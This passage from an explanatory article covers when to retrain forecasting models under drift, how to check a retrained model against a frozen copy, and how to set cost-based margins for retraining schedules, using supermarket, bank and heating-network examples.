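Under slow drift, a delay in replacing the model makes every model older by the same number of days, so it raises the error but leaves the best retraining interval unchanged. After a temporary change, a delay can make retraining harmful when it would otherwise have helped. If the supermarket needed 38 days to replace its model, a version trained during the 30 days of roadworks would come into use after the road had reopened.

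### Checking the new model before replacing the old one

Checking new models causes part of the delay at both banks. At ING, a data scientist has to approve each new model, so Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues ruled out automatic overnight retraining.

On the exchange-rate data, four of the six retraining policies raised iTransformer's error, by 6% to 20%. Comparing each retrained model with the frozen one before using it might have prevented some of this increase.

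A fair comparison of the old and new models needs test days that neither has trained on. Analysts can hold back the latest few weeks from training, which leaves the new model slightly less up to date, or run both models side by side for a while, which delays the replacement. If a break prompted the retraining, the test days must come after it, since the old model will naturally do better on earlier days.

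Such a check can catch a bad model but can't confirm a small improvement. In the yoghurt example, the standard error of the loss difference after 30 days was 0.164 pots, on an average error of 10. A new model that was 5% worse would be three standard errors behind and easy to spot. One that was 1% better would show a significant advantage only about 15% of the time, even in a one-sided test. If the analysts required a significant improvement before every replacement, they would usually keep the old model even when the new one was better. It is better to reject a new model only if it does clearly worse.

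### A procedure for a system believed to be stable

If the analysts believe that the ice cream market is stable, they can retrain rarely and use a frozen copy to check that belief:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model and keep giving it new inputs.
2. Retrain the model in use at a long interval, such as once a year, on a long or expanding window.
3. Record both models' losses every day, and decide in advance when to test the difference and how large a gap would justify more retraining.
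4. Shorten the interval only if the gap is both statistically significant and larger than this margin.
5. Freeze another copy each year and keep the earlier ones.

The costs determine the margin. At one cent per unit of squared error and €40 per retraining, retraining once a year pays for itself if it lowers the squared error by at least 11, or 2.7% of the noise variance. In a stable market, the extra year of data in an expanding window would lower it by only about 4. Retraining twice a year is worth another €40 if drift makes a year-old model's squared error at least 44 higher than a new model's, assuming this gap grows in proportion to the model's age.

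One year of data is usually enough to detect a gap of that size. If the gap comes from a constant bias of 6.6 portions that the retrained model removes, the average loss difference after 365 independent days is about three standard errors from zero. A gap of 11 would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so a non-significant result after one year doesn't show that even yearly retraining is unnecessary. An equivalence test with a margin of 11 could show that it is unnecessary, but would need several years of data.

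The frozen copies should stay in the comparison for a long time because the benefit of retraining can grow. In the Munich heating network, retraining lowered the error by 4.4% in the first year and by 18% in the fourth. Freezing another copy each year reduces the role of luck and helps to date a change. If only the copies frozen before 2026 do badly, the market probably changed around 2026.

A gap that widens steadily is a reason to retrain more often. If the gap opens within a few weeks and then stays level, the analysts need only one extra retraining, once enough data has arrived since the change. They can then return to the yearly schedule.
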